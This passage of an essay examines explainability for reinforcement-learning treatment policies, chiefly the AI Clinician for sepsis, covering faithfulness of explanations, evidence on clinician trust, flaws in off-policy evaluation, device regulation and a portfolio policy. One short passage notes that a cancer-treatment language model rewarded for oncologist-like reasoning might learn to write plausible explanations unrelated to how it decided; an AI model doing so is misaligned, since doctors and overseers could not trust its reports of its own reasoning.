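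Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and want the field to replace post hoc explanation with verification, in which qualified experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. They think people can rely on a system because it performs consistently, without understanding it. One of them, Aldo Faisal, helped create the AI Clinician. The proposal suits a system that reads scans, but it is harder to apply to single doses, which nobody can check in this way. Experts would have to verify a treatment policy as a whole, which leads back to the 14,000 patients.

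### Whether an explanation supplies the grounds

Some critics accept premises 1 and 2 but dispute premise 3. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds readable models, thinks people need to understand high-stakes systems but that post hoc explanations do not help them do so. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that such an explanation is a second, simpler model. If it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. Because it does not, it is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when. Afroogh and colleagues build the same reasoning into their definitions, under which a model would not be a black box if a second model were completely faithful to it.

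Suppose a decision tree imitates a sepsis network and picks the same dose for 90 patients in 100. For the other 10, the tree explains a dose the network did not recommend, but a doctor would notice because the two doses differ. The 90 cases of agreement may be more misleading. The tree might choose a vasopressor because lactate is high, while the network was responding to some other reading that tends to rise with lactate. The doctor would see the network's dose with the wrong reason, and nothing on the screen would alert her to the error.

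Rudin's dilemma is a strong objection to imitations like this, but it does not apply to everything people call an explanation. An explanation can omit a great deal and still be true. For example, an explanation might state that "if this patient's lactate had been 1.5 and every other reading the same, the policy would have recommended no vasopressor". Anyone with access to the network can check this by changing the lactate value and running the network again. The statement is exact about one choice but reveals nothing else about how the network works. Experiments are needed to find out how often real explanations pass such tests of faithfulness.

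A true statement about the policy may still fail to give the doctor what premise 3 promises. She now knows that lactate made the difference, but not whether it should have. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) make this point in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. One of their examples is a heat map laid over a chest X-ray to show which areas influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia. The brightest area may contain both signs of disease and irrelevant detail, and the map does not show which the system used. The doctor has to guess, and she is likely to assume that the system used what she would have looked for. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that current methods can justify a decision about an individual patient, and recommend thorough validation of the system instead. They do think explanations are useful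 to developers auditing a model's general behaviour.

The same gap exists with doses. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) mention explanations that highlight important passages of text or tabulate the readings that fall within relevant limits. A doctor treating septic shock will probably be reassured to see low blood pressure and high lactate at the top of such a table, because she would check those readings herself. But the table would look much the same whether the policy had recommended a sensible dose or three times as much.

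The best reply to Ghassemi and her colleagues is to give up part of premise 3. Perhaps an explanation of a single decision cannot show that the advice is right, but it can sometimes show that it is wrong. If the doctor knows that the lactate reading came from a spoiled sample, and the explanation gives lactate as the main factor, she has a specific reason to discard the recommendation, even if she doesn't understand how the policy works in general. This defence is narrower than what advocates of explanation usually claim. It depends on the explanation being true, and it works only when the doctor has information that the policy lacks.

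Reading a whole model can also expose errors that no single case would reveal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A method that produced readable rules learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because the hospital sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using the rule to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers had a more accurate neural network trained on the same data but decided against using it on patients, partly because they could not tell what similar rules it might contain. Sepsis records can lead to the same kind of mistake, since doctors choose treatments according to how ill the patient already looks.

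Explanations are most valuable when the user and the policy disagree. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that people are especially reluctant to trust a system that contradicts their expectations without giving a reason. Its example is a navigation system that sends a driver on an odd route to avoid congestion. "There is a traffic jam ahead" would be a good explanation, because it gives the driver a fact she did not have and could check on the radio. The equivalent for a sepsis policy might be that holding back fluid now will lead to a better outcome tomorrow, which the doctor cannot check before she has to choose a dose.

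### Readable policies and the disputed cost in accuracy

Rudin's alternative is to build a model that people can read. The standard objection is that readable models perform worse. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) describes this as a general trade-off, in which more powerful and flexible models are also more opaque. If that trade-off always held, London's worry about patients would apply fully to Rudin's proposal.

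Rudin denies that complex models are always more accurate than simple ones. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful variables in a table, a carefully built simple model often does about as well as a complex one. She reasons partly that many different models usually fit a given dataset almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. Finding a simple model takes more work and knowledge of the subject, and a company may earn less from a formula that anybody can copy.

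Both sides can be right about different kinds of data. In an interview with The Edge Malaysia (2021), Theodoros Evgeniou of the business school INSEAD called black-box algorithms "by far the best" for accuracy in medical imaging. The article also reports that early research found little difference on less complex data, though black boxes were far more accurate on some datasets. The 48 named variables used by a sepsis policy look more like the kind of data that favours Rudin's argument than like an X-ray. But her best-known examples are predictions, whereas a policy makes a series of choices, so a small loss at each step might add up.

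Puiutta and Veith describe some direct evidence from reinforcement learning, an experiment by Verma and colleagues in a car-racing simulator. The researchers trained a deep network to drive, then searched for a short program in a readable language that imitated the network's driving as closely as possible. The network had faster lap times, but the program steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks it had not met in training. Which policy was "more accurate" depends on whether the goal is the best lap on a familiar track or safe driving on a new one, and a hospital would presumably care more about safety in unfamiliar conditions. However, the program received its inputs as ready-made measurements, so the experiment did not test driving from camera images.

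*Delphi*, a 2026 conference paper by Tao, Qin and colleagues, combines a deep Q-network with readable rules for treating sepsis, such as "if blood pressure is low and lactate is high, recommend a medium dose of vasopressor". Each rule carries a learned weight, and the final choice draws on both the rules and the network. When the team removed the rules, four of their five off-policy estimates of the policy's value fell and one rose slightly, so including the rules did not obviously make the policy worse. This is only weak support for Rudin, because the complete system still contains a network nobody can read and all five figures are estimates from old records.

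A readable policy meets only part of the demand behind premise 3, even if it performs as well as a network. It removes the danger of a false explanation, since the doctor sees the rule that chose the dose, but it doesn't show why the rule is a good one. A tree with three branches can recommend a dose solely because of the rewards its training algorithm added up, which is no justification by Swartout's standard. Still, a specialist can compare the branches with treatment guidelines and argue about them one at a time, which she cannot do with 24,000 weights.

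### Whether people refuse what they do not understand

Technical papers often state premise 4 as an established fact. In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) write that "it has been shown that transparency not only increases users' trust" but also their acceptance of a system. They cite one work for each half of the claim.

For trust, they cite *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008), a study of test users of CALO, a software assistant that learned its user's habits. The study identified eight themes that affected users' trust and concluded that explanations could address most of their concerns. This is a reasonable basis for a design guideline, but the study did not compare users' trust with and without explanations to see whether it rose.

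For acceptance they cite a 2000 paper by Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl, *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, which comes closer to an experimental test. Users of a film recommendation website saw 21 different ways of explaining why the system had suggested a film and rated how likely they would be to go and see it. A simple chart of how similar users had rated the film did best, and some explanations did worse than none. The experiment shows that the right explanation can make a suggestion more appealing to someone choosing a film, but this is weak evidence of how a doctor would respond to a recommendation about a vasopressor. Neither of the cited works concerns a policy learned by deep reinforcement learning.

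Puiutta and Veith had made nearly the same claim two years earlier. They first call transparency one key component in increasing trust and acceptance. A few lines later they write that a system must be trusted before people can use it confidently, and that "in order to be trusted, it needs to be transparent". Transparency has gone from contributing to trust to being required for it. Premise 4 needs this stronger claim, and even good evidence for the weaker one does not establish it. Qing and colleagues call the lack of explainability "the main bottleneck" to using deep reinforcement learning in the real world. That diagnosis depends partly on the claim that users are reluctant, for which they give no citation.

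Tao and colleagues also state without a citation that interpretability helps doctors understand and trust recommendations, but they then collect some evidence. Doctors rated both their system, which gave explanations written by a language model, and an earlier sepsis policy that gave none. Trust averaged 4.6 for the system with explanations and 4.3 for the one without. The two systems also recommended different treatments, so the difference in trust might have come from the doses rather than the explanations. The doctors' reasons for turning down a recommendation are more informative. In 20% of cases the explanation was not clear enough. More often the doctors thought the recommendation left out something important (30%) or was too simple to fit their clinical judgement (25%). Even a perfect explanation would not have fixed those recommendations, though it might have made their faults easier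 to see.

People also accept many things that nobody has explained to them. Lithium counts against premise 4 as well as premise 2, since doctors adopted it based on its results. Most doctors have not studied the trials behind most of the drugs they prescribe and rely instead on a regulator's approval or a professional guideline. If an intensive care society endorsed a sepsis policy after a successful trial, many doctors would probably use it without asking how the network chose its doses, though this is as much a guess as the claim that they would refuse.

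Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested another route to acceptance in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered, so a little control seems to have been enough. People who could adjust the model also forecast better, because it was more accurate than they were and small adjustments could not make its forecasts much worse. The treatment did not include an explanation of how the model worked.

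A doctor can already change any dose, so she has this kind of control, and Dietvorst and colleagues' finding is encouraging for adoption. But adjusting a dose changes the patient's condition at the next step, while in their task adjusting one student's predicted test score had no effect on the next student's. The policy can recalculate from the new readings, but frequent adjustments would produce a course of treatment that no one had evaluated. A trial would have to test the policy together with doctors who can adjust its doses.

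Premise 4 is therefore the weakest of the five as a general claim. Explanations may well help get some systems adopted, and they may be all that developers can offer for a new policy with no trial or endorsement. That should worry anyone who cares about premise 1, because explanations would then do the most to win acceptance where the other grounds for trust are missing.

### What institutions owe to affected persons

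Premise 5 still stands, because none of these objections concerns the patient's family, the borrower or the defendant. But it is still an open question what kind of reasons they are owed. The reasons could explain which facts about the patient, borrower or defendant led to the model's output, or why the institution used this model, trained in this way, to make decisions about people.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas (2018) distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A model is inscrutable if it is too complex for anyone to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow it but cannot see why the relationships it uses should hold. Suppose a short, readable decision tree prescribed less fluid for patients admitted on a Monday. Anyone could read the rule, but a fuller explanation of the model would not show whether it reflected something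 real, such as weekend staffing, or an accident in the data. Selbst and Barocas argue that judging such a rule requires an account of how people made the model, including what they chose to predict, which data they used and what alternatives they rejected. They want developers to record those choices so that others can examine them later.

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the affected person instead. She bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after one's own interests when dealing with an institution that has power over one's life. A borrower needs to know the rules to plan for the next application. If the lender has made a mistake, he needs to know enough about how it reached its decision to point the mistake out. People also need to know the purposes behind the rules so that they can object to the rules themselves.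 An explanation can meet these needs without making the borrower trust the lender, and it may help him challenge the lender.

Her argument calls for both kinds of reasons. A borrower whose file contains someone else's unpaid debt needs to know that the debt affected the model's output in his case, which the bank's reasons for adopting the model would not tell him. A borrower who thinks it unfair to score people by postcode needs an answer from the people who decided to do it. Where the law requires reasons at all, it does not always distinguish the two kinds.

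Some decisions made with reinforcement learning cannot be explained without discussing the institution's part in them. Gajane and colleagues describe a study that used 88,666 job applications to a large American firm to test a learning method for choosing whom to interview. The method scores each applicant by estimated quality plus a bonus that is larger when the firm knows less about applicants of that type. The bonus leads the firm to interview people it might otherwise overlook and learn from the results. In the test, it more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected. It also raised the quality of the selected group, measured by how likely they were to be hired.

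Suppose that one applicant has an estimated quality of 0.30 and a bonus of 0.02, and another has an estimated quality of 0.25 and a bonus of 0.10. The second gets the interview, with a score of 0.35 against 0.32. If the first asks why and is given a complete explanation of the calculation, he will learn that the firm thought him the better candidate but wanted to learn more about people like the other one. The decision may be entirely defensible, given what the firm had been missing, but somebody at the firm has to defend it by giving the reasons for experimenting and the evidence that the experiment is worthwhile. A hospital that adopts a sepsis policy is in the same position when a family asks why it let the system influence the dose. If the hospital has no trial to cite, it cannot answer them with a faithful explanation of the network's calculation.

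## Medicine: what doctors, patients and regulators ask for

An intensive care doctor has a few minutes to decide whether to give the dose a policy recommends or override it. Later she may have to defend that decision to colleagues or a court, and someone has to tell the patient or the family what the doctors did and why. An explanation might help with each of these tasks. Much of the dispute about medical policies is over a separate question, how to tell whether patients do better when doctors follow them.

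### Overriding, answering and informing

In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a small group of intensive care doctors and nurses in London about the AI Clinician. They showed some of the clinicians the record of a 45-year-old woman with severe sepsis, including the treatment she had received and the treatment the system recommended. Seven hours into treatment, her mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) was 99, far above the usual target of 65, and she was producing very little urine. The AI Clinician recommended nearly twice the fluid she was getting and about a third of the vasopressor.

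One nurse objected to extra fluid because the patient was passing so little urine and might become overloaded. A senior charge nurse accepted the case for fluid but could not see why the system recommended keeping a little vasopressor after blood pressure had reached its target. A ranking of the variables behind the dose would not have shown her what was likely to happen if the vasopressor stopped. Knowing how the system usually behaves would not have helped either, because on average it recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give, the opposite of its advice here.

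A first-year doctor said that at night, with few colleagues around, the advice would be worth following only if it was sensible and agreed with the doctor's own view, and that a colleague's second opinion would still be better. Doctors who follow a policy only when it agrees with them may feel reassured, but their patients get the same treatment they would have got without it. The interviews covered one case in one hospital trust, so they show what kinds of reasons staff ask for but not how common each request is.

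To defend a decision afterwards, a doctor needs reasons that other people can examine. If she rejected the extra fluid because of the patient's urine output, a colleague could check the chart and disagree. If she had given the fluid because it had the highest Q-value, they would have little to discuss. She could defend that choice better if she could say how many similar patients had received that much, how they had fared, and which of the policy's inputs she had checked. The hospital would also have to record which version of the policy made the recommendation.

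Patients in septic shock are often too ill to discuss a dose, but patients with colon cancer usually have time to talk before treatment starts. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* that several first treatments may be defensible for the same patient. Doctors have to balance effectiveness against side effects, other illnesses and the patient's preferences. The patient needs to hear about the alternatives. If the developers rewarded a policy for survival but not for avoiding nerve damage, the patient would probably rather know that than which laboratory values led to the recommendation.

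Because the right dose isn't known, doctors also can't learn where a policy fails by checking its advice against later test results, as they can with a diagnostic system. Sivaraman and colleagues write that individual decisions about fluid and vasopressors strongly influence sepsis outcomes on average, but that their effect on any one patient is "largely unknowable". A doctor could follow a bad policy for years without being able to tell from her own experience that it was bad.

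### Estimating a policy's effect from old records

Off-policy evaluation tries to answer the question using patients whom doctors treated without the policy. In its basic form, importance sampling, it gives weight to patients who happened to receive what the policy would have recommended. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the method for sepsis. Three of the AI Clinician's creators were among the authors. The formulas are

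V = (1/N) Σ wₙ Rₙ

wₙ = Π πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

V is the estimated value of the new policy, N is the number of patients, and Rₙ is the total reward for patient n. The symbol Π means that the ratios for all of that patient's time steps are multiplied together. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take one patient's record and note the reward, for example plus 100 for survival or minus 100 for death.
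2. At each step, find the probability that the new policy (πₑ) would choose the dose the doctor actually gave. Divide it by the probability that doctors (π_b) give that dose to patients in that state.
3. Multiply these ratios together to get the patient's weight, wₙ.
4. Multiply the reward by the weight, do the same for every patient, and take the average.

The division corrects for how rare a course of treatment was. Say a policy recommends one dose at noon, which doctors give to half of such patients, and another at four o'clock, which they give to a quarter. Only one patient in eight would receive both, so a patient who did gets a weight of (1/0.5) × (1/0.25) = 8 and counts as eight patients.

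A fixed policy, which always picks the same dose in the same state, gives that dose a probability of 1 and every other dose a probability of 0. If the doctor departs from the policy even once, the patient's weight is zero. If doctors match the policy with probability 0.4 at each of 10 steps, the chance that they match it throughout is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. At that rate, about 2 of the 17,083 admissions in the records used for the AI Clinician would match. With 18 steps, the most a patient in those records could have, the expected number of matches falls to roughly 0.001.

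Each of the 2 patients in the 10-step example has a weight of about 9,500. If both survived, the estimated value of the policy is about 112, although no policy can score above 100. If one died, the estimate is 0, and if both died, it is minus 112. Komorowski and colleagues used a variant called weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate between minus 100 and plus 100, but it still depends on 2 people. The estimate is also biased, and the bias disappears only as the number of matching patients grows.

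Another weak point is the estimate of how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. No database records how likely a doctor was to choose a given dose, so researchers have to estimate it from the treatments patients received, and the errors multiply with each step. If the true probability is 0.4 at each step and the estimate is 0.36, the weight given to that patient's record is almost three times too large after ten steps.

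The method also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, a 2019 article also co-written by members of the AI Clinician team, warns that an analysis might link earlier fluid with worse outcomes if it fails to adjust for clinical context. This adjustment is hard for one decision and much harder for a sequence in which each treatment affects the next.

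Gottesman and colleagues tested several versions of off-policy evaluation on 19,275 intensive care patients. They sorted patients' readings into 750 states, learned a policy from four fifths of the patients, evaluated it on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight in the estimate. Their stays averaged 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for patients in general, so the estimate depended on patients with unusually short stays. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched just 167 patients.

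One of the weighted estimators gave the highest value to a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors. The only patients whose care matched that policy were those doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with. Another estimator reduced the noise by using a model of how patients respond, and it gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy. But the model greatly overestimated how well patients would do. Its own estimate of the learned policy's value, about 70, would have required every patient to survive and leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

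### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues claimed in 2018 that the value of the AI Clinician's treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of doctors' treatments. They also reported that mortality in a separate group of patients was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the system's recommendations.

A policy can produce the second finding without benefiting patients. Gottesman and colleagues made the same kind of graph for their own learned policy, plotting mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. They then drew the graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Both produced similar curves, and for vasopressors the three were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy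 that mostly recommends small doses will come closer to the doses that survivors received. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged a further flaw in their own graph. Because it averaged each patient's dose gaps, someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, focused on the claim that the AI Clinician's policy had a higher value than the doctors'. They noticed in the 2018 article's results that giving no drugs had outscored the doctors in most of 500 repetitions. They attributed this to importance sampling. The doctors' score includes patients who died despite good care, whereas the AI Clinician's score gives almost no weight to patients it would have treated very differently. A policy could therefore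 score well by disagreeing with doctors in the hardest cases.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy scored well because its estimate used only untreated patients, who were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their explanation of the no-drug score is correct, but it means the method can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors. Their argument about the AI Clinician doesn't follow. If the patients whose treatment matches a policy at every step are mostly those who recover quickly, the policy will be judged on unusually healthy people however much vasopressor it recommends. Researchers would have to examine those patients to rule this out.

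Jeter and colleagues also go too far when they write as though importance sampling had shaped the AI Clinician's training, so that it learned to avoid treating very sick patients. The AI Clinician's developers computed its policy from counts of what happened to patients after each treatment, without importance-sampling weights. The weights could at most have influenced which of the 500 candidate policies the developers selected.

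Their most striking example comes from their own reconstruction of the AI Clinician, not the original system. The reconstruction used one-hour steps and data from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. It recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the target for hours. Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that the patient's real doctors had also tolerated a mean pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, and suspected circumstances that the data did not show.

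To show that the AI Clinician stayed close to normal practice, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This suggests that single recommended doses are not far from normal practice, but a sequence of them may be, since three independent choices that each occur 5% of the time would occur together in only 1 patient in 8,000. The team also simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and predicted a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This comparison checks the simulation's average result for ordinary treatment, but not its predictions for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

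The two sides were closer on what should happen next. Komorowski and colleagues called off-policy evaluation "a very difficult problem", accepted that their first model could have learned some incorrect decisions, and said it needed prospective testing on new patients as doctors treat them. Some later researchers stopped using off-policy evaluation for sepsis. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) omits it on the grounds that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could get a very high score.

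The records may also not contain the answer. *How Consistent Are Clinicians* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) used data from 33,779 patients to train models to predict how the severity of a patient's illness would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Models given the doctors' doses were hardly more accurate than models without them, and shuffling the doses between patients made little difference. The doses varied, but apparently not in ways that had a measurable effect. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have failed to learn a real effect. If the models did not miss one, a better estimator will not help much in choosing between two sensible policies from data like these.

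### Which doubts an explanation can settle

Researchers can find serious faults in a policy without a trial. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many had died, while the data contained no equally sick patients who went untreated. The algorithm therefore rated an option that doctors had hardly tried above options with known bad results. Another of their policies put too many patients on ventilators. It could identify people who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The problem disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options.

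Ranking a policy's inputs can raise doubts about it, as happened with a steroid policy from Vienna. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, trained neural networks on 3,051 intensive care admissions in Amsterdam to choose a daily steroid dose for patients with sepsis. They then ranked the inputs by their contribution to the policy's choices. Most of the top inputs, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, were unsurprising, but protein in the spinal fluid, which doctors seldom measure, also ranked high. The team suggested that having a reading at all might have mattered, because it usually means that doctors suspect a neurological illness.

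A doctor who knew this could ask whether the recommended dose would change just because a colleague had ordered a spinal tap. Anyone with access to the networks could check by removing the reading and rerunning them. If the dose did change, a hospital where doctors order the test more freely than in Amsterdam would have good reason to distrust the policy. Bologheanu and colleagues nonetheless presented the ranking as evidence that the policy relied on plausible clinical variables.

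The ranking could not show whether the policy was right to give steroids less often. The policy withheld them on 62% of patient days in the test data, compared with 52% for the doctors, and gave less weight to whether the patient needed vasopressors, which is the main reason doctors prescribe steroids in sepsis. It may have identified patients who would do well without steroids, or it may have shown the bias towards withholding that Bologheanu and colleagues expected, since doctors give steroids to sicker patients, who die more often.

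A policy may be sound even when its reason seems implausible, because it might have found something doctors have missed. Jeter and colleagues worried that the AI Clinician could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. They suggested that the four-hour steps might be responsible. If a patient's pressure collapses, a doctor gives a vasopressor and the pressure recovers, all within one step, the summary can show a normal pressure together with the drug. Komorowski and colleagues answered that current practice is not a gold standard and that more patients might benefit from a low dose. They cited a 2019 randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment improved control of shock.

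Researchers could settle part of this disagreement by tracing an AI Clinician recommendation to the patients whose data produced it and checking their original readings for brief collapses in blood pressure. They would still need a trial to find out whether early low doses save lives. The trial that Komorowski and colleagues cite offers limited support because its finding concerns control of shock, the kind of short-term result they had refused to use as a reward.

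Explaining one policy can also hide how arbitrary it is. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. A doctor could receive an accurate explanation of the first policy's recommendation without learning that another run of the same program would probably have recommended something else. The developers have to test for this and tell her what they found.

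### How far the systems have come

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence a medical policy needs into six rungs. Zhao regards a good result on old records as an early step that can justify further testing, not as evidence of better care. The review discusses explanations only briefly, to warn that a plausible post hoc explanation may not be faithful, but the sepsis and steroid policies suggest what explanations can add at each rung.

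| Rung | Question | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and reward make clinical sense? | Doctors can object to a badly chosen reward or a missing variable |
| Identification | Can old records support the comparison? | Doctors can see where a recommended dose has few precedents |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Very little |
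| Stress testing | Does it still work when conditions change? | Developers learn which inputs to vary |
| Prospective study | Does it help when staff use it? | It may change how doctors use the advice, but cannot replace the result |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Staff may notice that the reasons for recommendations have shifted |

The AI Clinician has reached the fifth rung. *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* (Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal, 2022) reported that the system had entered prospective evaluation in four British intensive care units, and also described an experiment on how its advice affects prescriptions. Being under evaluation is not evidence of benefit. Studies on the fifth rung range from cautious ones, in which a hospital runs the policy on live data without showing anyone its recommendations, to trials that randomly assign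 patients or wards to care with or without it.

Zhao describes the literature as mostly retrospective, with few prospective evaluations. Studies of acute care commonly use one or two intensive care databases. The steroid policy, for instance, had been tested only on patients from the Amsterdam database that supplied its training data, so no one knew whether it would suit another hospital.

Some other uses are easier to test. In diabetes, as Gottesman and colleagues note, a policy can receive a reward at every step for keeping blood sugar within range, whereas a sepsis policy may receive one only at the end, based on whether the patient survived. More frequent feedback makes individual insulin doses easier to judge, though good blood sugar readings do not guarantee fewer complications years later. Anaesthesia also allows close control, and Zhao cites a 2014 study of a learned policy for the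 anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers.

Randomised evidence is more common for phone apps that encourage healthy behaviour. In a micro-randomised trial, researchers repeatedly randomise whether each person gets a message, such as a suggestion to take a walk, and compare what people do next. An unhelpful message does little harm, so researchers can experiment in ways that would be unethical with vasopressors. But Zhao points out that these studies often measure a short-term response, such as activity after a prompt, which may not lead to lasting health benefits.

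Zhao considers both the way a system presents its advice and the doctors who use the system to be part of the intervention that a trial tests. If a hospital added a persuasive explanation after a successful trial, doctors might follow recommendations they had previously rejected, and the trial's results would no longer reflect how patients fare.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning are at an earlier stage. Chen and colleagues used the records of 950 patients in San Francisco to build a system that chooses the first treatment for colon cancer. The model starts with a one-line summary, requests more information, and recommends a treatment. A second language model compares its work with the oncologist's documented decision and gives up to five points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment and reasoning. The total is divided by 15, with deductions for format errors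 or failing to recommend a treatment in time.

Training raised a small model's average score on 142 new patients from 0.34 to 0.61. GPT-5.2, a much larger general-purpose model that OpenAI has since surpassed, scored 0.51. On 34 of these cases, the trained model scored 0.60 and four oncologists scored 0.57.

The score measures agreement with what one doctor decided and wrote down. No time passes in this setting and no treatment takes effect, so the comparison does not show that the model treats cancer as well as an oncologist. The four practising oncologists averaged only 2.9 out of 5 for their choice of treatment, most likely because competent doctors often choose differently. Chen and colleagues call the comparison suggestive, given the small number of cases.

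Their system also receives part of its reward for reasoning that matches the oncologist's notes. This could teach it to consider the right facts, or equally to write explanations that sound like an oncologist's, whether or not they describe how it reached the recommendation.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, a doctor's ability to review a recommendation can determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them when treating a patient. Software that analyses medical images or certain signals from patients does not qualify for the exemption.

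A short decision tree whose branches follow treatment guidelines could plausibly meet the review condition, but meeting it with a deep network would be much harder. Even with a ranking of variables, the doctor would still have to trust the recommended dose itself, and in septic shock she may have no time to review anything. If a policy fails any of the conditions, its maker will generally need FDA authorisation and evidence of safety and effectiveness.

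The exemption is reasonable where a doctor can check the advice herself, since her judgement then protects the patient. It is less reassuring for a learned dosing policy, because she may be able to check every reason given for a dose and still not know whether another dose would have worked better. A developer could meet the conditions by providing a good explanation, and so avoid having to show the FDA that patients benefit, although the explanation would not be evidence that they do.

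European law has no such exemption. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies software that informs treatment decisions by the harm those decisions could cause. Software falls in the highest class, class III, if the decisions could lead to death or irreversible deterioration, as a wrong vasopressor dose could. An independent body must then assess the maker's evidence, which normally includes a clinical investigation. An explanation may help show that the software is safe, but it does not exempt the software from these rules. The EU AI Act adds duties on transparency and human oversight.

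British medical device law, which dates from 2002, covers software intended to guide treatment. Before testing an unapproved device on patients, its maker normally has to notify the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which can object. Since June 2025, makers of devices used in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor them in use and report serious incidents. For a learned policy, Zhao recommends tracking how often doctors override it and how different groups of patients fare, and responding to a significant change by reviewing the policy, withdrawing it or running a new prospective test.

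## Finance: what risk managers, supervisors and customers ask for

A portfolio manager can see every evening how much a trading policy has made or lost, whereas a doctor may never learn whether one dose was right. People who oversee trading therefore worry more about what the policy might do next than about whether a single decision was correct. Risk managers need to set limits on the policy, clients want to know how it invests their money, and supervisors want to know whether it could damage the bank or the market. In lending, the applicant asks for an explanation, usually after being refused a loan.

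The two settings also use different technology. Researchers have applied deep reinforcement learning to choosing portfolios, executing large orders and hedging, which means making trades that offset the risk of something the bank holds or has sold. The Financial Times reported in 2017 that JPMorgan was using LOXM, a program trained partly by reinforcement learning, to execute share orders in Europe. Most lending systems, by contrast, predict how likely an applicant is to default, and the lender refuses those whose risk is too high. Much of the writing on explaining credit decisions is therefore about predictions rather than policies.

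### A portfolio policy and the limits on it

Guan and Liu (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, describe a policy that divides a sum of money every day among the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American firms.

The state has two parts. For each company it includes four technical indicators, which are formulas traders apply to recent prices to judge the strength and direction of a trend. It also includes an estimate of how much each pair of shares tends to move together. That makes 30 × 34 = 1,020 numbers. The action is a set of 30 weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, each giving the share of the money to put into one company. The reward for the day is

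r = ln(Σ wᵢ yᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight on company i and yᵢ is its new price divided by its old one. With half the money in a share that rises 2% and half in one that falls 1%, the sum is 0.5 × 1.02 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 1.005, and the reward is about 0.005. Adding up the daily rewards gives the logarithm of the portfolio's total growth, so the policy learns to make the final sum as large as possible.

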